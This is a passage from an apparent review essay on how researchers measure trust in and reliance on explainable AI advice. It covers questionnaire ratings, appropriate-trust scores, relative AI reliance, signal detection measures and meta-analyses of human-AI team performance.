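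The studies' results also differed far more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis estimate that the true correlations have a variance of 0.009 (a standard deviation of about 0.095). If they are normally distributed around the average, about 95 per cent of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38. Explanations therefore seem to go with higher trust in most settings, but the average is a poor prediction of the correlation in any particular setting.

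Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires and surveys, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation of users. The result is therefore mostly about what people report, and it does not show that explanations have a weak effect on reliance. In Park and colleagues' experiment, confident wording had no effect on trust but a considerable effect on whether people reported errors.

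### Why ratings and actions diverge

Scharowski describes the link between trust and reliance as probabilistic. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other factors also affect the decision. The most obvious is obligation, since a bank clerk who must follow a credit-scoring system relies on it whether or not she reports trusting it. Participants in these experiments were free to reject the AI's advice, so the results cannot show how often obligation makes people at work rely on AI they do not trust.

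Checking an explanation also takes effort, which people tend to avoid. Buçinca and colleagues think this may be why their participants accepted so many wrong recommendations that came with ingredient lists. In the simplified task, people had rated the lists as more mentally demanding than the photographs. In the real task, they could avoid that effort by accepting the AI's answer. They may also have thought the AI more competent because its explanations required more thought. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment tested neither.

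In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep specialists to mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in patients' overnight recordings. An AI helped either from the start or afterwards, as a check on the specialist's own work. Most of the specialists preferred help from the start, which was faster, although the later check produced more accurate counts. People's stated preferences may therefore depend as much on their workload as on their opinion of the system.

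Reliance also depends on how much people trust themselves. A doctor who thinks the flu software is right 80 per cent of the time has reason to follow it if she expects to be right 70 per cent of the time on her own, but not if she expects 90, even though she trusts the software equally in both cases. Low trust in themselves could explain why so many of Röber and colleagues' participants chose the AI when they lacked some of the information about a house. Röber and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be one reason men relied on the AI less.

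People also have little reason to act on their opinion of a system when nothing is at stake. Gao and colleagues' participants lost nothing by accepting bad code. The researchers acknowledge this but expect it to have affected all three conditions equally. That is doubtful, because only one condition offered detailed explanations, and reading them took effort. A programmer responsible for the code might have read more of them and overridden the AI either more often or less often.

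Most trust questionnaires ask about a system as a whole, whereas a doctor decides whether to rely on it for one patient at a time. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) compared people's trust in a whole system with their trust in its individual predictions. They asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to evaluate an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Participants rated their trust in each of 15 predictions and filled in a 30-item questionnaire about the whole system before and after these ratings.

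Average trust in the whole system barely changed, from 3.93 to 3.89 out of 5. Each participant had seen one of five sets of cases, and the AI performed better in some sets than in others. The set they saw accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variation in their trust in single predictions, but only 0.2 per cent of the variation in their later trust in the system.

Ventura and colleagues also varied what people learned beforehand. One group saw that blurring or rotating a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. This group's ratings of single predictions differed from those of a group given minimal information, but its ratings of the whole system did not differ after the researchers accounted for background differences such as how readily each person trusts AI in general. Users can apparently keep a good opinion of a system while doubting a particular prediction. Ratings of single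 predictions may therefore be a better guide to decisions, but this experiment cannot confirm that because participants never had to act on a prediction.

People may also be unaware of what influences them, and a questionnaire cannot record an influence that the respondent has not noticed. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which the type of explanation affected how much radiologists relied on an AI, mostly without their noticing. They also cite work by Gaube and colleagues (2021) on clinicians who said they were sceptical of an AI's advice but relied on it anyway.

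### Why behaviour is ambiguous too

Researchers who measure behaviour instead of asking people about their trust still have to interpret what they observe. Agreement with an AI is especially hard to interpret because people may agree for reasons unrelated to trust.

One reason is that people's decisions can match an AI's recommendation by coincidence. Gao and colleagues' participants mentioned the AI in less than 4 per cent of the reasons they gave for their decisions. Most of the reasons were about the code, such as whether it was readable or correct. When participants saw only a recommendation, nobody mentioned it, yet two-thirds of their decisions matched it, compared with the half expected from random guessing. Much of the agreement may have come from people who reached the same conclusion independently, although some may have followed the AI without saying so. In their experiment on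 health advice, Kopka and colleagues avoided this problem by recording participants' decisions before and after the advice, which showed who had changed their minds.

The same doubt applies to Park and colleagues' ratings of agreement. A worker who agrees that some behaviour is unacceptable may have already held that moral view. Such prior views could also explain part of the high correlation between agreement and trust, since people may regard a system that shares their values as a better judge.

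Haste is another reason, because a person who accepts the AI's answer to finish sooner leaves the same record as one who trusts it. In Gao and colleagues' pilot study, one of the five participants finished in less than five minutes and another took more than fifty. The researchers suspected that the fast ones had hardly reviewed the code, so in the main study they required a written reason for each decision. Even then, someone took only 13 seconds to decide on a change that came with at least 254 words of written comments, far too many to read in that time.

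Even when people actually rely on an AI, trust may not be the cause. Röber and colleagues interpret lower reliance among men as a possible sign of lower trust, but people who trust an AI will also reject its advice if they trust themselves more. The amount of reliance also does not show whether it was wise. GPT-4o's recommendations always matched what had happened to the code changes in the real project. The high agreement with brief comments could therefore mean that the comments helped people review the code well, or that people would have accepted any recommendation that came with a few plausible reasons. The experiment would have needed some wrong recommendations to distinguish between these explanations, and Gao and colleagues propose including them in future work.

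Researchers who record only behaviour also cannot tell what motivates it. A hospital that wants to know why its doctors avoid the flu software will not find out by counting how often they use it, but it might by asking them.

### Where ratings and behaviour agree

Ratings and behaviour match best when the difference between conditions is large. In the food experiment, participants reported more trust with explanations than with recommendations alone (3.56 against 3.17) and gave more correct answers (74 per cent against 68 per cent). Gao and colleagues found that trust and agreement were both lowest when participants saw no explanation. In both experiments, the two measures gave different results only when one kind of explanation was compared with another, which is the comparison researchers need to choose an explanation method.

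Reported trust and behavior also agree when errors are easy to notice. Workers in Park and colleagues' experiment trusted the system least when it produced contradictions or invented details, which they reported far more often than missing steps. Trust ratings are therefore most misleading when users cannot see that something is wrong.

The most direct evidence about individuals comes from Kopka and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.35 between people's trust scores and switching to the AI's health advice. People who reported more trust were more likely to switch, but trust scores accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in who switched. A trust score therefore helps predict how a group will respond to advice, but is a poor guide to what any one patient will do.

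## Appropriate trust as a measurable outcome

If trust ratings poorly predict what any one person will do, researchers can score people's decisions directly. Löfström and colleagues propose this in their meta-survey, defining appropriate trust by what users do so that researchers can compare it across experiments.

Their reasoning starts with the user's mental model. They regard it as a container for the subjective criteria, because a change in any of these, such as the user's expectations, also changes her picture of the system. Researchers can't look inside the container, but they can observe its results. A user with a good mental model should accept the system's right predictions and reject its wrong ones, and researchers who know the right answers can count how often she does:

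score = (right predictions accepted + wrong predictions rejected) / all predictions

Löfström and colleagues call this "the user's accuracy". They still consider subjective criteria crucial and think researchers may need to follow them when evaluating a single explanation method. They recommend the score for comparisons between methods.

The score is easier to defend than the idea that appropriate trust is a container for the subjective criteria. Users with very different mental models can make the same decisions. A doctor may reject a wrong diagnosis because the explanation gave weight to the patient's identification number, or because she examined the patient and knew better. The score is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which subjective criteria changed, or whether any did. Löfström and colleagues accept that the score doesn't directly show how users experience explanations. It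 therefore replaces the subjective criteria in comparisons rather than measuring them indirectly.

### The user as a classifier

Löfström (2023), in *On the Definition of Appropriate Trust*, develops the proposal further. A user who decides whether to trust each prediction is sorting predictions into two classes, so researchers can evaluate her with the tools they already use for classifiers. Löfström adapts a table by Yang and colleagues (2020) and divides the user's decisions into four kinds:

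- True trust (Tt): the user accepts a right prediction.
- False trust (Ft): the user accepts a wrong prediction.
- True mistrust (Tm): the user rejects a wrong prediction.
- False mistrust (Fm): the user rejects a right prediction.

Two ratios then describe the two ways of going wrong:

user precision = Tt / (Tt + Ft)

user recall = Tt / (Tt + Fm)

User precision is the share of accepted predictions that were right, and a low value indicates over-reliance. User recall is the share of right predictions that the user accepted, and a low value indicates under-reliance. Löfström combines them in an F1 score, which is high only if both are high, and proposes this as the measure of appropriate trust:

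F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2Tt / (2Tt + Ft + Fm)

Löfström illustrates this with an earlier study in which six experts judged how software had classified newspaper texts. They accepted 11 of 12 right predictions and 7 of 12 wrong ones, which gives a precision of 0.61, a recall of 0.92 and an F1 score of 0.73. She concludes that the experts tended to trust the system too much, which fits the earlier study's finding that explanations had persuaded some of them to accept its predictions. She left out predictions with a probability near 50 per cent because they had no clear label, although users might need an explanation most in these cases.

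Löfström considers 0.73 an acceptable level. But if the experts had accepted every prediction without reading anything, their precision would have been 0.50 and their recall 1, giving an F1 score of 0.67. Uncritical users can score high because the formula does not include true mistrust. Rejecting a wrong prediction helps a user's score only by keeping Ft from rising.

### Two users with the same score

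Neither score reliably identifies a user who accepts everything. Suppose the flu software gives the right answer for 80 of 100 patients. User A accepts all 100 answers. User B accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share of cases handled correctly | 80% | 80% |
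| User precision | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| User recall | 1.000 | 0.875 |
| F1 score | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| Acceptance of right answers minus acceptance of wrong answers | 0 | 0.375 |

By the meta-survey's score, A and B have equally appropriate trust, although A accepted every answer, right or wrong. A's F1 score is even slightly higher. Only the last row shows the difference between them. It gives Youden's index, which is the percentage of right answers a user accepted minus the percentage of wrong ones. B accepted 87.5 per cent of the right answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, a difference of 37.5 points, while A's difference is zero. The index averages zero for any user whose acceptance doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, including one who rejects everything or tosses a coin.

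The problem gets worse as the AI improves. If the AI is right about 95 patients in 100, a user who accepts every answer scores 95 per cent. A user who rejects four of the five wrong answers, but also ten of the right ones, scores only 89 per cent. An explanation that led people to accept every answer would therefore score higher than one that helped them catch most of the errors.

In a task with two options, the score in the meta-survey is also not a new measure, because it equals the accuracy of the user's final decisions. If the only possible answers are "flu" and "not flu", a user who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition by Wang and Yin that reflects this equivalence. A researcher who reports both appropriate trust and final accuracy for such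 a task is reporting the same number twice. The two differ only when there are more options, because a doctor who rightly rejects a diagnosis of flu may then choose another wrong diagnosis.

Subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for correct answers removes the advantage of accepting everything, but makes the result less precise when errors are rare. If five of 100 answers are wrong, a participant who accepts one more of them lowers the difference by 0.2. Researchers can include more wrong answers than the AI would normally produce, but participants then use a less accurate system than real users would.

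### The user's first answer

None of these scores accounts for what the user would have decided without the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, regard this as the main weakness of the usual measures, because a user may agree with the AI by coincidence. Like Kopka and colleagues, they ask participants to answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, a procedure that researchers previously used to study advice between people.

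They then count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right. From these they calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Both measures range from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues report them as a pair because people may be good at accepting correct advice but bad at resisting wrong advice, or the reverse. They exclude cases where the user initially agreed with the AI, because nobody can tell whether the user then relied on the AI or on their own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses the same approach to study systematic AI errors, also excludes these cases.

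The ratios show differences that acceptance rates don't. Suppose two doctors each have the same record as User B, accepting 70 of the 80 right answers and rejecting 10 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, with right advice | 20 cases, switches in 10 | 10 cases, switches in none |
| Right at first, with wrong advice | 12 cases, keeps her answer in 10 | 10 cases, keeps her answer in all |
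| Relative AI reliance | 0.50 | 0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.83 | 1 |

Doctor 2 never changed her mind, so the 0.375 difference between her two acceptance rates came entirely from her own medical knowledge, not from any explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure with 200 online participants and excluded one. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake and received a 12-cent bonus for each correct decision. The AI was 86 per cent accurate in general, but the researchers selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI.

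| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The researchers conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance, since people with explanations switched to correct advice more often (p = 0.05) and self-reliance did not fall significantly (p = 0.54). They argue that people who were merely following the AI more often would also have accepted more wrong advice. But this argument is weak because the experiment measured self-reliance imprecisely. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 8 points around the 2.4-point fall in self-reliance, so it could have fallen by as much as AI reliance rose.

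Participants without explanations hardly distinguished between good and bad advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 30 per cent of the time when it was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong. The researchers also interpret the self-reliance of 71.9 per cent as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but it reflects a general reluctance to change their minds. With explanations, these rates were 39 and 31 per cent, which suggests a limited ability to tell good advice from bad.

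*Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a way to separate reluctance from discernment. It uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. The hit rate H is the probability that a person accepts right advice after initially disagreeing, which is relative AI reliance. The false alarm rate F is the probability that she accepts wrong advice after initially disagreeing, which in a two-option task is one minus relative self-reliance. With z as the function that converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, the usual formulas are:

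sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong, where 0 means not at all. A positive bias is a general tendency to reject advice. Applied to the group averages from Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the formulas give a sensitivity of 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them, while the bias falls from 0.56 to 0.40. The explanations may therefore have made people slightly more discerning and more willing to follow the AI. These values are rough because they are calculated from group averages, which don't show differences between people.

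Asking people for a first answer may also change the behaviour being measured. Schemmer and colleagues cite research which found that people rely less on wrong advice if they first do the task alone. People may also become attached to their first answer, which could explain why participants in this experiment relied so little on the AI. The procedure is also hard to apply at work, since few doctors would have time to diagnose every patient twice.

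When first answers are unavailable, *Beyond AI advice* estimates acceptance by comparing people who received advice with people who did not. If 60 per cent of people answer a question correctly on their own and 80 per cent do so after correct advice, the hit rate is 0.5, because half of the possible improvement has occurred. With this method, nobody has to answer twice, but it cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

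### Relying too much and failing to tell cases apart

Even with the user's first answer, a researcher judges each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right, which the user could not know in advance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this leads to contradictions. Suppose an AI chooses between two options for each of 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor accepts 85 of the right answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, so she makes 14 errors. Nine come from accepting wrong answers, so she seems to rely on the AI too much. Yet she would have made only 10 errors by accepting every answer, so she also seems to rely on it too little.

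Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to do so. They define her reliance level γ as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from her own:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her own answer)

Under one definition, the appropriate level of reliance is how often a rational decision-maker would follow the AI. This imaginary decision-maker sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's, knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. A person who follows the AI more often than this over-relies on it, and a person who follows it less often under-relies.

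Suppose a doctor and the software disagree about 40 patients, half of them young and half elderly. The software is right about 16 of the 20 young patients, and the doctor is right about 16 of the 20 elderly ones. A rational doctor would follow the software for every young patient and her own judgment for every elderly one. She would follow the software in half of the cases and make 32 correct decisions. If she always followed the software, or always followed her own judgment, she would make 20 correct decisions.

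Guo and colleagues call the rational result the benchmark (R) and the best result from always following the same side the baseline. The difference between them, Δ, is the most that anyone can gain by choosing case by case, which here is 12 correct decisions. If B is a person's actual result and Rᵐ is the best result possible at her own reliance level, her losses are:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

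discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

The table shows three doctors. A doctor who follows the software for only half of an age group is assumed to pick those patients without regard to whether she or the software is right.

| Follows the software for | Correct decisions | Best possible at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All young patients, no elderly ones | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
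| Half of each group | 20 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| All young patients, half of the elderly ones | 26 | 26 | 0.5 | 0 |

The doctor who follows the software for half of each group relies on it as often as she should, but for the wrong patients. She needs explanations that show when the software is likely to fail. The doctor in the last row chooses her cases well and only needs to follow the software less often, so a warning about its overall accuracy might be enough.

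Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was optimal, but this reduced their performance very little. Almost all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help users recognise when an AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust in it.

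They also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment, which, like Schemmer and colleagues' later one, used fake hotel reviews. Some participants saw highlighted words and others learned how accurate the AI was. Both groups had a similar reliance loss, but the group that knew the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. Lai and Tan measured trust with a simple acceptance rate, which could not have separated the two losses.

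The framework's weak point is the rational benchmark. Estimating it requires knowing how likely the person and the AI are each to be right in each kind of case, but every test question or review has its own text, so researchers see few comparable cases. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed the rational decision-maker knew the observed outcomes, which overstates what anyone could achieve and counts bad luck as poor discrimination. They also tried grouping similar cases, which gives a lower estimate, and report that their conclusions did not change.

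### Decisions about numbers

Most of these measures assume that advice is either right or wrong, but an AI that estimates house prices is nearly always wrong by some amount. Mehrotra and colleagues found no article in their review that explained how to calculate appropriate trust for such tasks.

Löfström suggests borrowing from conformal regression, a method that puts an interval around a model's estimate so that the true value falls inside it with a chosen probability. The user would give such an interval herself. If she says a house will sell for between 280,000 and 320,000 and it sells for 310,000, she is right. She can widen the interval when she is less certain.

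This turns a numerical estimate into a yes-or-no outcome. But a user can always be right by giving a very wide interval, so researchers would have to penalise width or set the confidence level in advance, as conformal regression does. The interval also records what the user believes about the house, not whether she accepts the AI's estimate. Löfström does not explain how two outcomes, inside and outside the interval, fill the four categories her formulas need.

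*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points to another measure for numerical tasks, weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between them. Someone who first says 300,000, sees an AI estimate of 340,000 and settles on 330,000 has a weight of 0.75. This measures how much she relied on the AI, but not whether that reliance was appropriate.

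Guo and colleagues' framework also works for numerical estimates because it compares payoffs, and a payoff can depend on how close an estimate is. Their third reanalysis used an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. On a common payoff scale, people did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no.

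### Whether these scores measure trust

All these scores come from what people do with an AI's output, so by the definitions of Lee and See or of Mayer and colleagues, they measure reliance rather than trust. The bank clerk who must follow a system she distrusts would get the same score as a colleague who trusts it completely. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole field for defining calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different things and then measuring them in largely the same way.

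Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed work on appropriate trust from 2012 to June 2022 and found that few researchers define what they are studying. Of the articles they sought to read in full, 312 (75.3 per cent) gave no definition of appropriate trust or a related concept. The 65 articles in the final analysis all defined the concept at least implicitly, because the review required it. A quarter of these introduced new definitions, often with no connection to earlier work.

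Mehrotra and colleagues sort these definitions into beliefs, intentions and actions. They class appropriate trust as a belief, and define it as a state in which the trust a person forms from her beliefs about a system equals the system's actual trustworthiness. On this view, a score such as Löfström's belongs with actions. In their example, a person using a navigation system for the first time follows every instruction, so her reliance is 100 per cent, but she might need many journeys to trust it completely.

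Researchers can measure more directly whether a belief is appropriate. Löfström describes an approach by Merritt and colleagues (2015), who asked people how reliable a system was and compared their answers with its actual reliability. If a doctor believes the flu software is right 90 per cent of the time and the true figure is 80, she overestimates it by ten percentage points. This approach comes closer to measuring trust as an attitude, but it cannot show whether she recognises errors. Users A and B might both correctly estimate 80 per cent, even though A accepted every wrong answer.

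About 40 per cent of the articles that Mehrotra and colleagues analysed measured appropriate trust through people's reports, about 26 per cent through behaviour and about 20 per cent through both. The rest presented theories or frameworks without measuring it. In most studies of reported trust, researchers varied a system's reliability and checked whether trust ratings followed. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that trust can move in the right direction and still be far too low, for example when people rate a nearly perfect system poorly and a perfect system only slightly higher.

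Schemmer and colleagues' experiment provides evidence that trust and reliance differ in practice. Explanations changed how often people switched to correct advice but not how much they said they trusted the AI. People who reported more trust accepted more correct and incorrect advice, though both effects were small. Trust was therefore related to how often people followed the AI, but it did not make them better at choosing when to do so.

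Some researchers have responded by dropping the word "trust" for these scores. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats appropriate reliance as behaviour that researchers should measure separately from trust. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of which also collected subjective measures.

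Changing the name has not produced agreement. Ten of the 22 studies take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view of appropriate reliance, ten take the view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two study how far the AI dominates the user's decision. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares how these views label the same behaviour. When a user starts with a wrong answer and switches to right advice, the label is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer and colleagues' view, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. A reader who saw only the labels might think two of these results were good and one was bad.

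The objection is therefore correct, but how much it matters depends on what the measurement is for. A hospital that wants to know which explanations help its doctors reject wrong diagnoses can measure reliance and ignore what the doctors feel, but a researcher can't use reliance alone to claim that an explanation improved trust. Löfström and colleagues hoped that such scores would overcome the difficulty of measuring a subjective criterion, but the scores measure reliance instead.

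### What counts as a good score

Löfström and colleagues found no threshold for appropriate trust or for the other criteria. Löfström later described a user precision of 0.61 as acceptable because it was above 0.5, but half of the predictions in her example were right, so accepting all of them would have given 0.5. She also recommends measuring users before they see explanations, which would show whether the explanations improved the score but not whether they improved it enough.

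A perfect score is not a realistic target either. The rational doctor who follows the software for young patients and her own judgment for elderly ones makes the best possible use of what she knows, but her relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both only 0.8, because the software is sometimes wrong about young patients and she is sometimes wrong about elderly ones. Schemmer and colleagues recognise that nobody can detect errors that follow no pattern, and propose a threshold based on results, under which reliance is appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Their participants did not reach this threshold.

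Mehrotra and colleagues point out that the right level of trust can also change during use. An automated car may be highly reliable in dry weather but much less so in rain, so a driver whose trust was appropriate when she set out may trust the car too much once it rains.

Thresholds also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the flu software recommends sending a patient home, and such recommendations are right 80 per cent of the time. If sending a seriously ill patient home does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary test, the doctor should order the test. The expected harm of following the software is 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for ordering the test. A researcher who only counted accepted and rejected predictions would conclude that she relied on the software too little, since she rejected four right recommendations for every wrong one. Guo and colleagues'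 framework avoids this error if the payoffs reflect the harm to patients, but somebody has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

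## Human-machine performance as the test of an explanation

Davis and colleagues call trust an "insufficient metric" for explanations and want researchers to measure utility instead, meaning how much an explanation helps someone do a particular task. For example, if a hospital wants more correct diagnoses, researchers can compare explanations by counting the correct diagnoses made with each, without scoring anyone's trust or reliance.

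### Why usefulness might replace trust

Davis and colleagues observe that most explanations have no correct version to compare them with. Researchers can check a model's diagnosis against the patient's illness, but they usually have no record of the model's true reasons. Charts have the same problem, and researchers evaluate them by giving people tasks to do with them.

Davis and colleagues also warn against designing explanations to maximise trust. They think trust should grow as people use a system and find it reliable and helpful. An explanation that raises trust directly could bypass this process and hide the system's limits, so people would trust the system more than their experience justifies. They liken designing for trust to "metric hacking", or improving a score without improving what it is supposed to track.

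They present the warning as a suspicion and do not test it. The experiment on the fat content of meals supports part of it. A designer who went by trust ratings would have chosen the ingredient lists, which left people worse at catching the AI's errors. But the experiment lasted one session, so it cannot show whether inflated trust would survive months of use.

### Four conditions

To measure utility, Davis and colleagues propose comparing four conditions: the human alone, the machine alone, the human with the machine, and the human with the machine and its explanation. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly and the flu software alone diagnoses 85. Doctors who see the software's answers get 80 right, and doctors who also see its explanations get 83.

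| Comparison | Difference | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Human with machine, against human only | +10 | Whether the software helps doctors |
| Human with machine and explanation, against human with machine | +3 | Whether the explanation adds anything |
| Human with machine and explanation, against machine only | −2 | Whether the doctor adds anything |

A researcher who compared only the first and last groups of doctors would find 13 more patients diagnosed correctly and might credit the explanation with all of them, although 10 of the 13 came from the software's answers. The explanation helps, but the last row shows that patients would do slightly better if the software decided alone, at least if only correct diagnoses matter.

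Davis and colleagues regard the second row as the main test. Ideally, everyone does the same task, and a randomly chosen group gets the explanation. If the two groups did not differ significantly, Davis and colleagues would reject the claim that the explanation is useful. That is too strict, because a small experiment can easily miss a real gain of three patients in 100.

Davis and colleagues give an example from Yang and colleagues, who asked people to identify a tree's species from a photograph of one leaf. Yang and colleagues left out the human-only condition because untrained people could not be expected to identify the species unaided. People who saw the classifier's answers did about as well as the classifier alone, and those who also saw explanations did better than both. Davis and colleagues reasonably call this strong evidence that the explanations helped. They also interpret the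 match between the classifier and the people without explanations as a sign of too much trust. This is less convincing, because someone who knows nothing about leaves has no better option than to follow the classifier.

### Finding out why a model erred

Davis and colleagues describe tasks for users, developers and people affected by a model's decisions. In one task for developers, participants see an image that a classifier got wrong and work out why. The researchers first label the cause of each mistake, such as a blocked view of the subject or too few similar images in training, and check that different labellers agree. Participants then describe the causes, some with explanations and some without. An explanation is useful if it helps people name the right causes.

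This test does not depend on trust. A developer who discovers that her wolf detector responds to snow has succeeded, whether or not she still trusts the detector.

The labels are the weak point, because labellers may agree on a plausible cause when the model failed for another reason. An explanation could then score well by confirming what people would have guessed. Researchers can avoid this by building the fault into the model, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they trained a classifier on pictures of wolves in snow. Davis and colleagues propose a related task in which participants must discover that a model relies on an accidental clue, such as the rails in pictures of trains.

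### Whether explanations help people beat the AI

Early tests of joint performance seemed to favour explanations, but in all eight earlier papers that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) re-examined in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI alone had done better than the people it was helping. In one of them, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone scored 87.0 per cent. When the AI is more accurate than the people it helps, they can improve a great deal just by following it more often.

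Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations produce complementary performance, where a human and an AI together do better than either alone, so they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. They earned a bonus for each correct answer. In the two review tasks, the AI was right 84 per cent of the time, and participants earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90 per cent, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

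The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were highlighted words or passages, selected by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, the researchers adapted explanations from a preparation book, because they found no automated method that could write reasonable ones.

All the teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks. With the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when LIME also highlighted words that supported the recommendation. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and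 less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second most likely answer when it was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with doubtful recommendations but did not significantly improve their accuracy, perhaps because they became suspicious without knowing the right answer.

Comparing explanations with confidence percentages is a stricter test than the one Davis and colleagues propose, in which the human-with-machine group would see only the recommendation. The result therefore does not show whether explanations are better than a recommendation alone. The comparison is still sensible in practice, because a percentage is easier to read than an explanation.

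People's opinions of usefulness were a poor substitute for measuring it. With the beer reviews, 70 per cent rated the AI's help useful when it came with explanations that a researcher had written and adapted to the AI's confidence, compared with 57 per cent when they saw only the AI's confidence. People were no more accurate with the explanations than with confidence alone. Replacing a questionnaire about trust with one about usefulness would therefore repeat the problem that Davis and colleagues want to solve.

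### What the meta-analyses found

Meta-analyses put results from different tasks on a common scale by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation of individual scores:

standardised difference = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If doctors' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

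In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found 393 articles but could use only nine. People performed better with an AI and its explanations than without help, with an effect size of 0.59. But the estimated effect of adding explanations to an AI's predictions was only 0.07 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30).

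This interval is too wide to show that explanations are useless. The estimate comes from only 11 comparisons, two of which tested confidence scores rather than explanations in the usual sense. Schemmer and colleagues expect the true effect in a new experiment to lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so some explanations may help considerably and others may do harm.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined more broadly whether people and AI do better together. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (an effect size of −0.23).

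The human-AI combination outperformed both by 0.46 when humans were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. In one set of experiments with the same design, people were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the combination scored 69 per cent against the AI's 73. People were better than the AI at classifying birds, and there the combination scored 90 per cent against their own 81.

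This is a problem for one of the tests that Davis and colleagues propose, in which people accept or reject a model's decisions. They say the experiment can show a benefit only if the machine is better than the human. Vaccaro and colleagues found that in those conditions, people and machine together tend to perform worse than the machine alone. The test can still show whether an explanation helps people, but it is unlikely to show complementary performance.

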